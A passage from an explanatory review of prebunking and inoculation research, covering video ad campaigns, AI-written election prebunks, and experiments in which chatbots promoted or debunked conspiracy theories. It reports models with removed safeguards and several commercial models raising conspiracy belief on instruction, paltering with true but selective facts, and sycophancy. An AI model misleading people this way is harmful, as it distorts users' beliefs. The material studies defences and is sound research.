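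Prebunking can also make people distrust a source in general. Orchinik and Rand's warning reduced persuasion without clearly lowering trust in AI, while Ibrahim and colleagues' banners lowered trust without clearly changing people's judgements. Measuring trust is therefore a poor substitute for testing what people learn.

General distrust might also be misdirected. Participants in Rathje and colleagues' study saw bias mainly in chatbots that disagreed with them, so a warning to look for bias may lead people to find it mostly in answers that contradict them. They would then dismiss the chatbot's corrections while still accepting its flattery.

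Finally, people can move away from the message's position, as the warned students did in Petty and Cacioppo's 1977 experiments. This seems unusual. In Wood and Quinn's review, warned people generally still moved slightly towards the message, and so did the average participant given DISARM's alerts or an intent disclosure.

Those averages could hide a minority who moved away from the chatbot's position. Such people are hard to identify individually because opinions also shift without any persuasion. Researchers would need to compare the spread of opinion changes among warned people with the spread among people who had no persuasive conversation.

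If the chatbot was right, a reversal (moving against its message) leaves someone further from the truth than if they had never asked. A reversal could be useful when the chatbot is sycophantic. Someone who becomes less sure of a view because the chatbot agreed too readily may be more willing to hear the other side.

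## Reaching whole populations, and changing the model instead

Advertising can put a prebunking video in front of millions of people for a few cents each. But the gains are small, and most field trials tested only whether viewers could name a manipulative technique, not whether they resisted it. Changing a chatbot protects all its users at once, and in one set of experiments an instruction to be accurate removed most of a model's ability to promote conspiracy theories. However, the videos dealt with propaganda and the models had instructions to mislead, so neither result applies directly to unintended influence.

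### The YouTube experiment

In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) tested five short videos made with Jigsaw, a Google unit that studies threats to open societies. Each video warned viewers about one manipulation technique, explained it and gave harmless, funny examples.

In the laboratory experiments, Americans watched either one of these videos or a video about freezer burn, then rated ten social media posts, about half of them manipulative. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much better the inoculated group was at telling manipulative posts from neutral ones.

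| Technique | Recognising it | Judging which posts to trust | Deciding which posts to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Incoherent arguments | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.10 (could be chance) |
| False choices | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.10 (could be chance) | 0.11 (could be chance) |
| Personal attacks | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

For every video, the effect on recognition was at least roughly twice the effect on trust or sharing. This is a reason to be cautious about the field trial, which measured only recognition.

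For that trial, the researchers ran the videos on emotional language and false choices as skippable YouTube adverts, aimed at Americans who had recently watched political or news videos. YouTube showed them to about 5.4 million people, of whom 967,347 watched for at least 30 seconds. Within a day, some of these viewers saw a headline and had to say which technique it used, if any. One headline presented better schools and less street crime as alternatives. Answers came from 11,432 viewers and 11,200 similar people who had not seen the videos.

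Viewers did about 5 percent better, giving four or five more correct answers per hundred people. That was just below the smallest effect the researchers had said in advance would interest them. The effect had been at least five times as large in the laboratory, where people had to watch the videos to the end and took the test straight afterwards.

The campaign cost about $0.05 per view, counting only people who watched for at least 30 seconds. If 4.5% of those viewers learned to recognise the technique, that is about $1.10 per person who learned it (0.05 / 0.045). This is cheap, but we don't know how long the lesson lasted or whether it changed what anyone believed. Every test headline used one of the techniques, so people who had become quicker to see emotional language everywhere would also have scored well. The comparison may also overstate the videos' effect, because people who keep watching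 an advert they could skip are probably more attentive than average.

### Google's later campaigns

Google and Jigsaw later ran much larger campaigns with Moonshot, a company that works against online harms. The results come mainly from interested parties. Google paid for Ecorys' review, *Google’s media literacy initiatives and partnerships in Europe* (2024), and Moonshot's *Building Resilience to Misinformation in Europe* and *Building Resilience to Disinformation in Ukraine* describe the company's own work.

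| Campaign | Gain in recognising a technique (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Poland, Czechia and Slovakia, 2022 | From no effect to 8.1 |
| Germany, 2023 | 5.4 on average |
| Indonesia, 2023 | 1.8 on average |
| Germany, France, Italy, Belgium and Poland, 2024 | 1.5 on average |
| Ukraine, 2024 | 8.7 on average |

The first campaign answered false stories about Ukrainian refugees and had 38 million views, but it generally failed in Slovakia. According to Ecorys, Slovaks in focus groups distrusted almost any message about migration and thought the videos oversimplified the subject. The German campaign therefore taught general techniques, using invented or uncontroversial examples. A campaign about chatbots would face the same choice. A video about how chatbots answer questions on immigration could look like taking sides, while a general video might not seem relevant to anyone's conversations.

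The 2024 campaign before the European elections reached over 120 million people and was the largest of its kind at the time. Some of its videos had no effect in Germany or Poland. Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations*, tested the same videos in surveys of 19,735 people and found improvements of roughly 0.08 to 0.38 standard deviations. The surveys are better evidence of discernment than the YouTube polls, because people also judged posts that weren't manipulative. But some of these researchers worked for Jigsaw or Moonshot, and the surveys didn't test whether people could resist a persuasive conversation.

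In Ukraine, the most successful video explained astroturfing, the faking of grassroots support, and improved recognition by 17.8 points. Moonshot suggests the video gave people a name for something they already encountered often. If so, a video about slanted chatbot answers might do less well, since few people notice the slant.

### Five months on Instagram

An Instagram trial seems to show a larger and more durable benefit. Van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026, *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*) showed British users aged 18 to 34 a 19-second video advert about emotional manipulation. In a poll up to ten days later, 60 percent of viewers recognised the technique in a headline, compared with 38 percent of a control group. Five months later the figures were 66 and 44 percent. The advert cost $8.25 per thousand appearances.

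Differences in who answered probably explain much of these results. The researchers couldn't fully randomise people, and they polled only viewers who had watched at least half of the video. To get 403 answers from each group, they had to reach 45,285 viewers and 188,137 people in the control group, so viewers were about four times as likely to respond. People who watch adverts and answer polls may also be better at answering them. That would explain why the gap didn't shrink in five months, when the effects of similar videos had faded within weeks in controlled experiments.

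### Trials that found no change in behaviour

Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, tested whether a video changed what people posted and shared on Twitter, now X. In two trials, they targeted 967,640 accounts with either the emotional language video or an unrelated one. The accounts followed users whose posts had been flagged as misleading. The researchers found no meaningful change in posting or sharing. In the first trial, about 0.47 percent of the posts containing links led to unreliable sites in both groups.

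This doesn't show that the video failed. For privacy reasons, Twitter showed the adverts to only some of the accounts on the researchers' list, mixed with others it chose itself. At most 7.5 percent of the intended audience saw a video, and the researchers didn't know which people those were. If the video had made viewers share 20 percent fewer unreliable links, the average for the whole group would have fallen by only 1.5 percent. Analyses of different periods around the campaign gave statistically significant results in opposite directions, which suggests that those results were due to chance.

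But Roozenbeek and colleagues also give reasons to expect small effects from any such campaign. To prevent someone from sharing misinformation, a video has to reach a person who would otherwise share it by mistake, rather than out of political loyalty. That person must then watch the video, learn from it and come across a misleading post before the lesson fades. If each of six such conditions ruled out half of the remaining audience, fewer than 2 percent would be left (0.5⁶). A chatbot user would have to meet similar conditions, including noticing that an ordinary answer is slanted.

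### Prebunks written by AI

Technique-based videos can cover many topics, but someone has to write a prebunk against a particular rumour before that rumour spreads. *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-4o could write such prebunks during the 2024 US presidential election.

The researchers recruited 5,432 registered voters in the last two weeks before election day. They assigned each voter one of two topics: outdated voter rolls, including supposed 150-year-old voters, or illegal voting by non-citizens. Some people got a prebunk on their topic, either as an article or in a conversation with a chatbot. The others got AI-written material about something else, such as making a plan to vote. Everyone then read two real articles promoting rumours on their assigned topic. About a week after the election, the researchers surveyed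 4,385 of the participants again.

The table gives the effect of the prebunk on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Outcome | Straight after | After the election |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in rumours on the assigned topic | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Belief in rumours on the other topic | −0.48 | −0.44 |
| Confidence in the national vote count | +0.16 | +0.08 (could be chance) |

Belief in the assigned rumours rose by 0.19 points when people read the articles without a prebunk, but fell by 0.13 points when they had one. About 60 percent of the prebunk's benefit remained after the election, although the survey on the first day may have worked as a booster. The gain in confidence was harder to detect later because Republicans became much more confident in the count once their candidate won.

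The prebunks worked better on rumours they hadn't addressed, probably partly because people had just read articles promoting the rumours they did address, which would have cancelled some of the benefit. The chatbot also used general facts about election security, which count against most fraud rumours. Linegar and colleagues see the result as a sign of broader resistance. But their main measures didn't include true reports of election problems, so people may also have become more sceptical of all claims about such problems, including true ones.

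Articles worked about as well as conversations. The article groups included only 624 people, so the study could have missed a small difference. Even so, a campaign with little money could reasonably start with articles.

A separate experiment by some of the same researchers covered five rumours and 4,293 voters. Savat (2026), in *Using AI to fight election misinformation works, WashU research finds*, reports that once experts had refined the AI's instructions, extra human review of each article did not change its effect. AI can therefore write prebunks quickly and on many subjects, which experts working alone can't do during an election. People still have to choose the rumours and supply reliable facts.

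This is harder to apply to chatbots themselves. Election rumours circulate in public, so a writer can find and answer them, but a chatbot's accidental slant may go unnoticed for years. A model asked to write a prebunk against its own slant might leave out the same facts again. Using persuasive AI to teach people to resist persuasive AI is also awkward, because readers who take the lesson seriously have a reason to doubt the prebunk, while those who accept it without question are practising the habit it warns against. An operator could reduce this problem by linking each claim to a source outside the chatbot. A dishonest operator could also use prebunks to turn people against a true claim before they heard it.

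### Adverts, schools and notices

Google paid for its own campaigns, but a charity or public body could also buy the adverts. At the YouTube price, showing 50 million adults a video every two weeks would cost about $65 million a year (50 million × 26 × $0.05). The cost could be much higher because most people in the YouTube trial didn't watch for 30 seconds, and a bigger budget alone wouldn't reach them. Adverts also miss people who don't use the platform or pay to avoid advertising.

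The company that shows the adverts earns money from them, so it has a reason to cooperate. Ecorys adds that Google's campaigns helped the company respond to European rules on disinformation and to a code of practice it had signed. These reasons wouldn't necessarily lead Google to pay for a video about the slant of its own chatbot, Gemini. Hiding the sponsor is a poor way to win trust. *Inoculation hesitancy* reports that people were more willing to watch an inoculation from Harvard than from Meta, and points out that Google's name appeared nowhere in the YouTube videos the company helped make.

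Schools have more time, so pupils can practise on real AI answers and find out where they went wrong. Public education budgets would pay for most of the teaching, though companies sometimes provide materials and training. Google's philanthropic arm, for example, has funded teacher training for Be Internet Awesome, an online safety programme. Companies have good reason to support lessons that can make pupils familiar with their products, but less reason to cover those products' faults in depth. A curriculum developed independently of these companies would avoid that conflict of interest.

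School lessons miss nearly all adults. Moonshot aimed its 2024 campaign at people over 45 partly because they are harder to reach than young people in full-time education. Age may be the wrong way to choose an audience for prebunking against chatbot persuasion. In Costello and colleagues' experiments on conspiracy theories, neither age nor politics was reliably linked to how much a chatbot could persuade people. Those who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users were harder to persuade.

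A notice in the chat window reaches people when they need it and costs almost nothing to display. It misses people who have stopped reading notices and those who use the same model through another company's app that doesn't show them. The main disadvantage is to the provider, whose product may become less trusted or less pleasant to use if the notice works. European law requires a label telling users that they are dealing with an AI, but not a disclosure of the AI's intent. A live alert would cost more than a notice because another system has to check every reply.

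Customers may not push providers to do better either. In the first two experiments by Costello and colleagues, people rated a chatbot that argued for a conspiracy theory as more informative and less adversarial than one that argued against it. In the first experiment, people's trust in AI also rose slightly more after they talked to the chatbot that argued for the theory. A provider that judged its model by user ratings alone could therefore reward the wrong behaviour.

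### An instruction to be accurate

The alternative is to change what the chatbot says. Costello and colleagues tried this in their experiments, where chatbots argued for or against a conspiracy theory that each person was unsure about. The first used a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed, and the second used the standard version. In the third, they told the standard version to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The table shows how far belief moved on a 100-point scale.

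| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |

OpenAI's safeguards made little difference, but instructing the chatbot to be accurate cut the rise in belief by about 60 percent. The exact reduction is uncertain because the figure compares before-and-after changes in separately recruited groups, but the difference is too large to put down to chance. The instruction didn't clearly reduce the chatbot's ability to talk people out of a theory. A good defence should make a chatbot less able to spread false beliefs without making it less able to correct them, and trials have yet to show that warnings and alerts for users do this.

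The instruction worked in two ways. In about 15 percent of conversations, the model refused to argue for the theory, and often ended up arguing against it as it listed the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, the model argued for the theory but less persuasively. By a rough calculation, belief still rose by nearly 8 points in these, so weaker arguments accounted for a little over half of the instruction's overall effect and refusals for the rest.

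Corrections also worked. After the first experiment, the researchers told people that the AI had misled them, and a chatbot rebutted the AI's false claims in a second conversation. Belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its level before the experiment. This fits McGuire's finding that a refutation worked as well after an attack as before it. But this correction came immediately and addressed claims the researchers knew were false, and after an ordinary conversation there is usually nobody to provide one.

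The fourth experiment compared models from different companies and allowed them to invent evidence. When told to promote a theory, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in it by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points. So a capable model can resist such instructions, but whether it does depends on how its developer trained it.

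People were also more cautious in public than in private. Even when a chatbot had persuaded them of a theory, they weren't clearly more willing to post in support of it. When the chatbot argued against a theory, the proportion willing to post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points. These were intentions about practice posts, but they suggest that false beliefs from chatbots may spread less readily between people than corrections do.

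### Accurate facts that mislead

When the chatbot was told to be accurate, only 6 percent of its claims in favour of a theory were false, yet belief in the theory still rose. Among conversations without that instruction, the most accurate quarter raised belief by about 11 points, nearly as much as the average. The chatbot could pick suggestive facts and leave out the context that explained them. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, and point out that a fact-checker can't flag a true claim.

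This is a serious limit for unintended influence, where a model may have made no false claims. In the congestion charge example, the resident gets a list of real drawbacks, and telling the chatbot to be accurate wouldn't remove any of them. The chatbot would need an instruction to include the facts that matter on each side. Developers would also have to check many answers together to find a slant.

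### Who should carry the burden

Training users arguably puts the burden on the wrong party. A developer can change a model once, whereas a campaign must reach millions of people, and reach them again as the lesson fades. Developers can also test a model on thousands of questions, while a user sees a few answers and often lacks the knowledge to judge them. A better model would also protect people who have never heard of prebunking. Roozenbeek and colleagues, who developed some of the best-known inoculation videos, say that changes to online systems must be considered alongside measures aimed at individuals, although they worry about freedom of expression.

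The usual reply is that no provider controls every model. Costello and colleagues removed GPT-4o's safeguards with further training, and three of the four companies' models in their last experiment promoted conspiracy theories without such changes. A campaign to mislead people can use a model that will do it. Even if the best developers are careful, users will need some protection from persuaders who use other models.

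That reply is much weaker when nobody intends the influence. People who ask for help with an essay aren't looking for a slanted model, and they will mostly use a popular one whose developer could improve it. So changing the model seems a better first step against accidental slants than training its users. Sycophancy is harder to fix, because a developer may lose customers by reducing it.

Changing the model also gives its developer more influence over what people believe. Developers can check a claim about voter rolls against public records, but they can't look up how much space an answer about a congestion charge should give to drivers and to bus passengers. A company that corrects an unintended slant has to make that choice itself, and will replace the slant with a deliberate one if it chooses badly.
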